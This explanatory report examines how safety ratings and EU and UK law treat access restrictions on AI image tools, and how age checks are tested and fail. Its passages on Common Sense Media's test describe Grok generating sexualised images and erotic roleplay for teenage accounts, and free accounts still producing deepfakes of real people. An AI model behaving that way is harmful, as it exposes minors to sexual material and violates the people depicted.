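The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. They cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with mitigations, and governing the whole process. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for addressing it moderately, and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may"). This matters for access restrictions because xAI, for example, says only that it "may" use tiers. Stelling and colleagues had already marked xAI down for discretionary wording, because it changed "would" in its February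 2025 framework to "may" throughout the August 2025 version.

The researchers scored only the frameworks, not other documents such as the reports companies publish with new models. They reasoned that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a report on one model may describe something the company did once. They also scored older editions than those described in the previous section, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

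### Paired indicators

Under SaferAI's method, a company's framework should set thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of the level of risk, usually the result of testing what a model can do. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the mitigations work, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a system refuses. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too. If the company can't achieve that, it should pause development or release until it can. It should also explain why that level of control would keep the remaining risk below the maximum it will accept.

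An access restriction can be a way to meet the control threshold in such a pair. Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at a model's ability to generate realistic explicit images. For the matching control threshold, it could require that no more than 2% of under-18 testers get into the feature, and use an age check to meet it. If tests showed 10% getting in, the company would have to improve the check or withhold the feature.

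Like any age check, this pair would do nothing about adults who make nudes of other adults. For that harm, the control threshold could be the percentage of attempts by adult users that produce a sexual image of a real person.

According to the criteria, a control threshold is a level that all the mitigations together must reach, not necessarily a specific mitigation. A promise to limit image generation to subscribers therefore isn't a control threshold, because it specifies a mitigation but not what the mitigation has to achieve.

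Access also matters when companies assess risk. Stelling and colleagues want companies to monitor signs of risk other than the model's abilities, such as who can use the AI. A company that followed this advice might require stronger controls when it opened a feature to the public, even if the model hadn't changed. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring such outside factors.

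### Where an access restriction earns points

Access restrictions can earn points from SaferAI. Its glossary lists deployment measures that include filters, refusal training, monitoring and know-your-customer policies, under which a company verifies who its customers are.

Some points are for the control thresholds that deployment measures must meet. OpenAI did best, with 75% for thresholds expressed in words. "Trust-based Access" was one of the three targets that earned it this score. Unlike a subscription requirement, that target can serve as a threshold because it describes how the people with access will behave. The researchers still found OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk too vague. No company scored above 10% for deployment thresholds expressed in numbers.

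Other points are for the deployment measures themselves. The researchers score how precisely the company defines its measures, what proof it gives that they will meet the threshold, and whether outsiders verify this. They combine the three scores as follows:

Deployment score = the larger of (0.6 × definition + 0.4 × proof) and outside verification

OpenAI got 50% for definition, 25% for proof and 25% for verification. The first part of the formula gives 40%, which is larger than 25%, so OpenAI's deployment score is 40%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also scored 40%, and no company scored higher. xAI got 25%, 10% and 0%, for a deployment score of 19%. It got the zero for verification after dropping, in August 2025, a commitment it had made that February to have outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses.

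Under this formula, strong outside verification can make up for a vague public description. This makes particular sense for identity checks, because a company may not want to publish details that would help people defeat them. The company could instead let an independent tester examine the check and then publish the tester's conclusion. No company has come close to earning points this way, since the highest score for verifying deployment measures is 25%.

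Access restrictions can also earn points as security measures. SaferAI has a separate category, containment measures, for keeping a model's parameters away from thieves and other unauthorised people. Meta's promise to restrict its most dangerous models to a few experts helped the company score 75% for containment thresholds expressed in words, but it scored only 10% for the equivalent deployment thresholds. An assessor who sees a high score for "access" should therefore check whether it refers to access by customers or by staff.

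An assessor can learn almost nothing about access restrictions from a company's overall percentage. Multiplying the published weights gives deployment measures about 4.4% of the total and deployment thresholds another 1.7%. Access restrictions share those six percentage points with filters, refusals and monitoring. Two companies could have the same total even if one had a careful plan for vetting customers and the other had never mentioned vetting.

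The individual scores are more helpful because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of them. An assessor can look up the criteria on deployment and see which wording the raters gave points for.

But even those scores show only whether a company has made commitments, and the researchers say they don't assess whether the commitments are any good. They point out that a company could score well for committing to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. By the same logic, a company could score well for defining an identity check that lets nearly everyone through. A company could also break its commitments. xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its tests, but it released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report. SaferAI's score for xAI also doesn't show whether limiting Grok's image generation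 to subscribers was a good idea, because the companies' frameworks don't include sexual imagery among their main risks.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven specialists in AI research and governance reviewed evidence on nine companies. The institute sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Each reviewer graded each domain from A to F, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F.

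The domain most relevant to sexual images is Current Harms, where xAI also got an F. It has nine indicators:

- four safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models respond;
- protection against people removing a model's safeguards through further training;
- watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can recognise it;
- user privacy;
- major safety incidents and the company's response to them;
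- military use of AI.

No indicator covers age checks, identity checks or paid tiers. A reviewer would most naturally credit an access restriction under the incidents indicator, which the institute added in this edition. It covers how companies handle harms that their systems have caused or allegedly caused. If a company responds to a scandal by limiting a feature to subscribers, a reviewer could see this as responsible, or as a sign that the company would rather charge for the feature than fix it.

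Incident records are biased toward access restrictions introduced after a scandal. When a company lets everyone use a dangerous feature, causes a scandal and then restricts access, reviewers can consider the restriction as its response. A company that avoided the scandal by restricting access from the start has only a clean record, which could also be due to luck or a small number of users.

The grade doesn't show how reviewers resolved such questions. xAI and Mistral, a French developer, both got an F for Current Harms, but may well have got it for different reasons. In its summary, the institute advises Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It doesn't give xAI that advice, and instead tells it to build a substantial safety team, test for more dangerous capabilities and link the results to binding mitigations. The flood of sexual images from Grok is an obvious possible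 reason for xAI's F, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much any one incident or response counted.

Reviewers had evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they could consider what xAI did about Grok's images in January, but not the framework xAI put into effect on 30 June.

### Why HELM Safety can't detect a paywall

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, is one of the four benchmarks. Researchers send a language model a fixed set of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, and grade its replies. A model that reliably refuses the harmful requests gets a high score.

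This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot's refusals, but the benchmark doesn't involve uploading photographs or generating images. Grok's image generation could turn pictures of strangers into sexual images without affecting the score. An assessor also can't assume that refusals carry over from text to images, because a chatbot may decline to write a sexual story about a named woman while its image tool turns her photograph into a sexual image.

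HELM Safety can't measure checks on users either. The researchers send prompts straight to the model, so they don't sign up as teenagers or try a subscribers' feature from a free account. A company's score would stay the same if it put its image tool behind a subscription, removed the subscription, or required a passport from every user.

A company can therefore do well on HELM Safety and still deserve an F for current harms. For judging an access restriction, the benchmark is useful mainly for describing what happens after someone gets in. If the chatbot refuses nearly all harmful requests from anyone, an access check that lets the wrong person in does less damage. This holds only for text, so an assessor would need an equivalent test of the image tool before saying the same about pictures.

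### Common Sense Media's test of Grok

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, used Grok. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok "Unacceptable" overall and on seven of the organisation's eight principles for AI. On the eighth, the responsible use of data, Grok received the lower risk rating of "High".

Testing ran from November 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the findings describe Grok as it was on 16 January. The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17. They used Grok where a teenager would find it, in the iPhone app, on the website, and through the @grok account on the social network X, which answers users in public. They tried free and paid accounts and tested text, voice, images, video and the "companions", animated characters that talk to the user. In the app, some accounts gave the user's true age and others a false one. The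 testers didn't try to defeat safeguards with sophisticated methods that most teenagers wouldn't have.

This design let them use accounts with a false age to test whether Grok could recognise a minor, and accounts with a true age to test how it responded when the account gave the user's real age. Assessors often confuse the two.

Grok failed to recognise minors. The website didn't ask for the user's age, and the app asked but didn't verify the answer. Grok also didn't change its behaviour when testers mentioned school, parents or being underage. Its age check therefore produced *false passes*, meaning it admitted people it should have excluded.

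### What Kids Mode showed

When the user gave an honest date of birth, the app restricted the account to the default chat, two voice modes for children (stories and a trivia game) and a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. The app also had a setting called Kids Mode, which was supposed to make Grok suitable for younger users.

Common Sense Media found that Grok still generated explicit, sexualised images with Kids Mode on. The chatbot held sexually explicit conversations with teenage accounts, and its Good Rudi companion engaged in erotic roleplay meant for the adult companions. Testers also received sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas.

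Better age verification wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the app already had the user's correct age and still provided content that under-18s shouldn't have had. Under-18 accounts also needed a paid subscription to generate images, so when a teenager received a sexualised image, both the age and payment restrictions had applied as xAI designed them.

An assessor looking at an age check should ask how often it misjudges a user's age and how often users it correctly identifies as minors still get adult material. A company could spend a great deal on lowering the first rate while the second stayed very high.

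The assessment describes what happened and shows examples but gives no failure rates, so it establishes that Kids Mode could fail but not how often it did. This is enough to reject a claim that Kids Mode keeps sexual content from children, but not to compare it with another company's version or to tell whether a later update improved it somewhat.

### Why the paywall got no credit

By 9 January 2026, xAI had put Grok's image generation behind a subscription in response to the outcry over sexual deepfakes. Common Sense Media gave xAI no credit for this. It counted the change against the company under four of its eight principles, including those on children's safety and accountability.

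The organisation's main reason was that xAI was "monetizing the surge" in these images instead of stopping it. Subscribers could still do what free users had done before. The organisation thought xAI should have removed the feature.

This criticism of xAI's priorities is fair, but a paywall that earns money can also reduce harm. The testers didn't count the images before and after the change, so they couldn't tell whether this paywall reduced harm.

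Their other reason is stronger evidence. On 15 January, after xAI had also restricted the editing of photographs of real people, testers found it "relatively easy" to make revealing deepfakes with a free account. If free users could still get such images, the subscription requirement wasn't keeping them out. The assessment doesn't specify whether this happened in the app, on the website or on X. The harm to the person in the photograph is the same either way, but a check that fails to stop people needs a different remedy from one that xAI applied only in some places.

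According to the assessment, X and xAI blamed the deepfakes on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking" of Grok. The hacking claim is hard to reconcile with the free-account result, because the testers had avoided sophisticated techniques. Blaming users' requests also undermines the case for the paywall, unless the company has reason to think that paying users will ask for something else.

### How the ratings respond to the same change

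The table takes four changes that a company could make and infers from each method how the rating would respond.

| Change | Stelling and colleagues | HELM Safety | Future of Life Institute, incident indicator | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company promises in its framework to vet users of a dangerous capability | Higher, more so if it says "will" and sets a threshold | No change | No direct effect | No change until testers meet the vetting |
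| It trains its chatbot to refuse more harmful text requests | No change unless the framework covers it | Higher | Little effect on incidents involving images | Better for text, no change for images |
| It puts an image tool behind a subscription after a scandal | No change unless the framework covers it | No change | Up to each reviewer | No credit if testers can still make the images |
| It introduces an age check that works | No change unless the framework covers it | No change | Up to each reviewer | Better, if the version for minors is also safe |

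Only a rater who uses the product can discover that a documented restriction doesn't work. But testers can't predict what the company will do with its next model, whereas a good framework can at least include some commitments about that model.

Companies' rankings depend on the rating method. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers evidence such as benchmark results and incidents, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Both results may be right, but averaging them would not be meaningful because the first rates documents and the second rates companies.

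The ratings also overlap. Safety Frameworks is one of the institute's six domains, and the four indicators in that domain have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. xAI got a D in that domain and 16% from SaferAI. An assessor who cites these scores as two separate marks against xAI is largely counting the same weakness twice.

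## What the law requires for AI-generated sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, regulators in the European Union have been able to fine a company for offering an image generator without adequate safeguards against sexual images of real people or of children. The company must reliably prevent people from making such images, but it doesn't have to make the generator incapable of producing them. Restricting who can use the generator is rarely enough by itself.

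British law requires services that offer lawful pornography to keep children out, which is an access restriction. Sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material, are illegal even if the user is a paying adult.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to the AI Act. One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

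The ban on intimate imagery has limits. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, exclude cartoonish bodies, nudes that don't depict an identifiable person, and partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. A tool that generates an image of a colleague in a bikini could therefore fall outside the ban, unless the image shows exposed buttocks, which the recitals count as intimate parts. The image might still break other laws.

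A *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market, can break either ban in two ways. It can offer a system intended to make the prohibited material, such as an app sold for undressing strangers in photographs. Or it can offer a system made for other purposes that foreseeably produces this material, if users can reproduce the result without significant technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second group includes general-purpose image generators, whose safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or people report.

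Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, "Now we are stopping it at source." That description is fair for apps built to undress people but too strong for general-purpose generators, since the recitals state that the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

### "Reasonable" or "effective" safeguards

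The Parliament's earlier version would have exempted developers and users who had implemented "effective safety measures", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The adopted version replaces "effective" with "reasonable and adequate", which sounds weaker because a company can take reasonable measures that fail.

The rest of the wording makes up for much of this, because a provider can't comply just by showing that it tried. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material. Under the recitals, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it.

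It is still unclear how much failure the law allows. The phrase "reliably prevent" in the binding article is stricter than "sufficiently reduce" in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law but don't let them override the articles, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the recital's weaker wording.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Its existing guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the new bans. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, therefore calls the recitals an important source for now on how the safeguards test should work.

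### How access restrictions fare under the EU test

The recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and "usage restrictions". The regulation doesn't define that last term, which could mean contractual terms, limits on what anyone may do with a feature, or limits on who may use it. William Fry notes that usage restrictions are only one of several measures, and infers that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

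Even if the term includes access restrictions, the provider still has to show that its safeguards work. Suppose a company limits a photo-editing tool to subscribers, and a subscriber uploads a picture of a colleague and gets back a nude image of that person. The company could have foreseen this, other subscribers can do the same, and nobody had to modify the system, so requiring a subscription doesn't reliably prevent such images. If the company receives complaints and leaves the tool unchanged, it also fails to correct reported misuse.

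The subscriber's card details might help the police, but the provider's duty is to prevent the image. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a statement carried by the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that removing content after the harm has happened is not nearly enough. The same objection applies to a check used mainly to trace offenders afterwards.

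Payment or identity checks could still contribute to adequate safeguards. If a filter blocks most attempts, and users who have given their names are less likely to keep trying to get around it, the filter and the checks together might meet a standard that the filter alone would not. The company would need evidence that the checks have this effect. William Fry advises providers to keep a documented assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable, evidence of their safeguards and testing, and a process for acting on reports. An outside assessor could reasonably ask for the same records.

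An age check would fail in the same way with adult users. A company that blocked everyone in the EU might keep its system off the EU market and so avoid the ban without adequate safeguards. But the AI Act covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. It's unclear how that would apply to a nude made abroad and posted in Europe, so a country block is a risky substitute for safeguards.

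The recitals do call for one kind of access check. If a system is intended to generate intimate material of real people, its distribution should include a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. That consent must be explicit, informed and specific to that generation or alteration. A box in which the user declares that the other person agreed would hardly meet this standard. The characters feature in OpenAI's Sora came closer, but people there gave permission for videos they hadn't seen, and permission to appear in a friend's videos doesn't extend to nudity.

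Access restrictions aren't available for open-weight models. Under the European Union's recitals, corrective measures against misuse should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, but the recitals don't exempt open-weight models from the ban. The developer would have to depend mainly on measures inside the model, such as cleaned training data and refusal training. One legal consideration is whether users can get around these without "significant technical modification", but the law doesn't specify how much further training counts as significant.

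### Who answers for the image

The EU also bans using an AI system to make the prohibited material. The ban doesn't cover accidental generation or lawful uses of a tool whose provider neglected its safeguards. William Fry points out that the AI Act exempts individuals from users' obligations when they act in a purely personal capacity. If a man makes a nude image of his former partner at home, national criminal law will usually apply to him, while the AI Act applies to the company whose tool he used. The company can't transfer its responsibility to him by verifying his identity.

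Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

National authorities enforce the bans, except where the AI Office has sole responsibility, including for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok would probably qualify on both grounds. For embedded systems, the starting point is the risk assessment that platforms must carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. A regulator may therefore first examine an access restriction as part of that assessment, as one of the platform's measures against risk.

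On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the possible availability of nudification apps on their services. According to The Brussels Times, it wanted to know how they prevent users, "including minors", from downloading illegal apps. Blocking only children from these apps would not be enough, because an app intended for making illegal images is illegal for adults too.

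### British rules on content and tools

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates online services, not AI models. Services that let users encounter one another's content must take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They must also remove such content quickly once they know about it. A social network can't meet these duties by charging for its image generator, because the duties also cover illegal content posted by subscribers.

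However, these duties under the Act concern what people encounter on a service, so they may not cover a stand-alone generator whose users can't share anything with each other.

The Act treats lawful pornography quite differently. A service that publishes it, including pornography generated by the service's own AI tool, must use age assurance that is highly effective at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out what that means in practice. A company whose tool generates fictional adult pornography can therefore comply by keeping children out, without removing the capability.

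Other laws apply to the person who makes an image. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one to be made. This applies whether the person used a free or a paid account.

The British government addressed the tools themselves in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025. The bill included an offence covering AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 the government said it would also use the bill to ban tools designed to create nude images of people without their consent. Such a ban depends on what a tool is for, so a dedicated nudification app couldn't avoid it by checking its customers' ages. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose generator with poor safeguards, which the EU expressly covers. An assessor should check the final wording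 of these provisions and whether they are in force.

### What authorities said about Grok's limits

Several authorities acted against X and xAI in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexual images of women and children. The authorities' early statements show what they thought of limits based on payment and location, but statements by spokespeople and investigators aren't legal rulings.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January to examine whether X had assessed the risks, protected users from illegal content, and kept children away from pornography. X had already limited Grok's image generation on the network to subscribers. The prime minister's office objected that this simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

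X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Ofcom welcomed these changes but kept its investigation open because it was also examining what had already gone wrong.

The location limit doesn't end X's duties under the Online Safety Act, because British users may still encounter images on X that people made outside the blocked places.

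A European Commission spokesman said the Commission didn't want to see such images, with or without a paid subscription. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Two days later, he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Limiting the tool to paying subscribers would not have satisfied that demand if they could still make the images.

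Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Malaysia's regulator complained that X had relied mainly on users to report abuse and hadn't dealt with the risks in the tool's design. The regulator lifted its block on 23 January, after X introduced further safety measures, and said it would keep monitoring the service. On 1 February, Indonesia conditionally lifted its block after X described its measures in a letter, but warned that it could block Grok again.

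All of these positions date from the first weeks of the scandal, so an assessor should check the current status of each investigation before citing it as a precedent.

### How far the lawful–unlawful distinction holds

These laws suggest that a company can make lawful adult material compliant by restricting who gets it, but that unlawful material stays unlawful whoever makes it. This general principle fits the British rules well but needs some qualification.

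Whether a nude image of a real adult is lawful can depend on whether that person consented. Unlike the other access restrictions, a consent check therefore tests a fact that can determine whether the image is lawful.

The law can also exempt a few people from its prohibitions. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Without authorisation, testers risk committing a crime by checking whether a safeguard works. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

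The European Union allows something similar for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence. Its recitals mention police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban. They also permit medical professionals to generate intimate depictions of a patient who can't consent, for diagnosis or treatment.

These permissions resemble vetted access because they depend on a person's role and purpose. But a company can't use the testing exception to sell the capability to customers it trusts. The authorised person tests whether the model can produce the material so that the developer can stop it from doing so for everyone else.

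An image can be illegal even if the provider has complied with the EU ban, because someone may defeat safeguards that were reasonable and adequate. The provider then has to respond to the misuse. A provider with inadequate safeguards can also break the law before anyone has made an illegal image. An access restriction can therefore count towards a provider's compliance, even where the images are unlawful for every user, if the provider can show that the restriction makes such images less likely.

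## Testing age and identity checks

A restriction that suits the harm can still fail if its check lets the wrong people in. Where British law requires a service to keep children away from pornography, whether the service complies can depend on how often its age check is wrong. Evaluators measure this by running the check on people of known age and counting the mistakes. They need to test separately what users see after the check, as Grok's Kids Mode showed.

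### False passes and false blocks

An age check makes a *false pass* when it admits a minor and a *false block* when it refuses an adult. Each has its own rate:

False pass rate = minors admitted ÷ all minors who take the check

False block rate = adults refused ÷ all adults who take the check

Engineers usually call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate, because NIST (the American standards institute) and others treat "old enough" as the positive result. A company could use the terms the other way round, so its definitions are worth checking.

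A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age check has a false pass rate of 10% and a false block rate of 5%.

| | Admitted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |

The check wrongly lets in 10,000 minors and blocks 45,000 adults. Although it is wrong about only one adult in twenty, adults make up a third of the people blocked because many more adults than minors take the check.

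The check is right about 945,000 people, and the company could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy. But a service with no check would be 90% accurate by the same measure, since 90% of its users are adults. An assessor should therefore ask for both rates and ignore the overall figure.

### Moving the threshold

An age estimator typically produces a number, and the company decides how high that number must be for a user to pass. Raising the threshold lets fewer minors through but blocks more adults, because the estimator itself hasn't improved. Suppose the company in the example makes its check stricter, and the false pass rate falls to 2% while the false block rate rises to 15%. Only 2,000 minors now get through, but the service blocks 135,000 adults, who make up 58% of everyone it blocks.

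Shops do something similar when they ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal limit is 18. The higher number is called the *challenge age*. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, measured its effect on facial age estimation for NIST, which keeps adding algorithms to the test. These are the results for one algorithm, from the company Cognitec, in the August 2025 update:

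| Challenge age | Minors who pass | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 26.4% |

Going from 28 to 31 achieved almost nothing for children and inconvenienced another six adults in every hundred.

The percentages depend on how the researchers weighted different ages. They gave younger ages less weight among minors aged 13 to 17, and weighted all adult ages from 18 to 71 equally. They offered these weights only as an illustration. Among 17-year-olds alone, 2.7% passed at a challenge age of 25.

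Most of the inconvenience to adults comes from the policy rather than from bad estimates. With a challenge age of 25, even a perfect estimator would send everyone aged 18 to 24 to another check. These are seven of the 54 ages in the adult group, or 13%, which is nearly all of the 13.9% in the table.

Those adults aren't locked out yet, because they can try the other check, such as an identity document. But minors can try it too. If everyone whom the age estimate stops goes on to this fallback, the rates for the whole process are:

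Final false pass rate = estimate's rate + (1 − estimate's rate) × fallback's rate

Final false block rate = estimate's rate × fallback's rate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the estimate passes 2% of minors and stops 14% of adults, and that the fallback passes 5% of the minors who reach it and stops 10% of the adults who reach it. The final false pass rate is 6.9% and the final false block rate is 1.4%. The fallback lets in most of the adults the estimate stopped, but it also more than triples the false passes, so a company that quotes only the 2% leaves out most of the minors who get through.

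### What Ofcom means by "highly effective"

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) explains how services that publish their own pornography can meet the legal standard. Children must be "not normally able" to encounter the material. Ofcom judges the whole process, including any fallback, against four criteria.

*Technical accuracy* is how well the method determines age in laboratory conditions. The company must test this with suitable measures, such as false positive and false negative rates, and periodically review whether newer technology would work better. If the method estimates age, the company should set a challenge age high enough to allow for the margin of error. Ofcom gives the example of an estimator that could be wrong by seven years for a 17-year-old, which would need a challenge age of 25.

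*Robustness* is how well the method works in actual use. Developers must have tested it in varied conditions, including poor lighting and awkward camera angles. The company must also take appropriate steps against any workaround that children could easily find and might reasonably be expected to use. If the method relies on a document, card or phone number, it needs a way to confirm that the item belongs to the user. Ofcom accepts that some children may still get through.

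*Reliability* requires that the same input give the same or a similar result each time, and that the evidence behind the result be trustworthy. Estimators can get worse as their users start to differ from the people in the training data, so Ofcom expects companies to keep monitoring them after launch.

*Fairness* means avoiding or minimising bias. The company should use methods trained and tested on people as diverse as the intended users, and compare error rates between groups.

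Ofcom lists methods that are capable of being highly effective, including facial age estimation, matching a photo ID to the user's face, credit card checks and confirmation from a bank. Using one of them doesn't guarantee compliance, and neither does a certificate. Asking users for a date of birth or accepting a debit card can't be enough.

None of the criteria has a pass mark. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*, the regulator decided against a numerical threshold such as 99% accuracy for now, though it may add one as testing develops. This is understandable while there is no agreed test, but "highly effective" therefore doesn't correspond to any particular false pass rate. An assessor who reads that a check meets Ofcom's standard still needs the company's figures. The company must keep a written record, which should include its test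 results, but it only has to publish a summary.

According to Biometric Update, Yoti, which sells age checks, complained that some of the methods on Ofcom's list would fail the robustness criterion because children could easily fool them. Yoti has an interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but Ofcom itself warns that a listed method can fail if a company implements it badly.

### NIST's tests of facial age estimation

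NIST's evaluation is the best public source of error rates for age-estimation algorithms. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages were on record, drawn from American visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

With a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%, depending on the algorithm. Those rates are for the immigration-office photographs and are averages across twelve groups, defined by sex and region of birth. An assessor therefore learns very little from a company that says only that it uses "facial age estimation". Even the vendor's name isn't enough, since 35.3% of 17-year-olds passed with one version of Neurotechnology's algorithm and 16.9% with the next.

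The testers' ages matter just as much. With the most accurate algorithms, only about 0.1% of 14-year-olds passed. A company could make a mediocre check look excellent by testing it mainly on younger children, so the researchers recommend a realistic number of testers of each age.

Error rates also differ widely between groups. One algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, but the rate was 17% for girls born in East Africa and 0.4% for boys born in East Asia. Most algorithms passed more girls than boys. Because these errors admit children, the check gives the least protection to the group with the highest error rate.

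Vendors often quote the *mean absolute error*, the average number of years by which an estimate is off. Hanaoka and colleagues say this is the wrong measure for an age check because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. In their tests on the same kind of photograph, one algorithm had a mean error of 2.5 years for young adults and passed 6.4% of 17-year-olds, while another had a mean error of 2.6 years and passed 1.9%.

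The evaluation provides much less evidence about robustness, because the researchers used stored photographs rather than live sessions and didn't test disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the camera. They did find that false passes increase with poorer photographs. The border photographs, which officers took with webcams, probably resemble a teenager's selfie more than the carefully posed office portraits do.

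Newer algorithms have improved somewhat. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gave the results as of May 2026. Dermalog had the lowest false pass rate with a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. An algorithm from Entrust had false block rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest so far. These figures come from different products, so they don't show that a company can buy a single check with 1.7% false passes and 6% false blocks. An algorithm that blocks unusually few adults may well let more teenagers through too.

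An assessor testing a live product will have far fewer test subjects. If 150 minors take a check and none gets through, the actual rate of false passes could still be about 2%. With no failures, dividing three by the number of minors tested gives a rough upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would therefore take about 600 minors without a single false pass, and showing this separately for girls and boys would take about 600 of each.

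### Australia's age assurance trial

Australia commissioned a broader trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers the tests of age estimation, in which 13 vendors took part. The evaluators ran laboratory tests and school trials, used mystery shoppers, and interviewed vendors. The report gives two totals for facial image tests, 27,457 and 28,514.

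The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Most also had a "true positive rate" of at least 92% for the 18+ threshold when the estimated age was 19 or more. In the usual sense of that term, this means at least 92% of adults passed. The trial's list of key statistics doesn't include how many minors passed, which is the number an assessor of an adult service needs most.

The evaluators called it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect an estimator to enforce an exact age without either some error or a buffer, and said that a buffer makes false blocks inevitable. Estimates were less accurate for some older adults and non-Caucasian users, and for some women near the age threshold. First Nations people were underrepresented in the training data.

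The government announced that the trial had found age assurance "effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit content. Error rates can't establish that, because they measure only how accurately a system judges age.

John Pane, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary findings, some of which his organisation said the evidence contradicted. The Free Speech Union of Australia, another campaign group, objected that the trial team had appointed the only peer reviewer. These objections don't show that any particular measurement is wrong, but an assessor choosing a vendor should prefer NIST's figures, which give the false passes for each algorithm.

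### ChatGPT's age prediction and adult mode

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT predicts whether a user is under 18 without first asking for a selfie or ID. The system was rolling out worldwide in January 2026, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age*. A model makes the prediction from signals such as how and when the person uses their account and how long it has existed. If it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT limits sexual and violent material, depictions of self-harm and some other content. An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal by uploading a government ID or by taking a selfie, from which the verification company Persona estimates their age.

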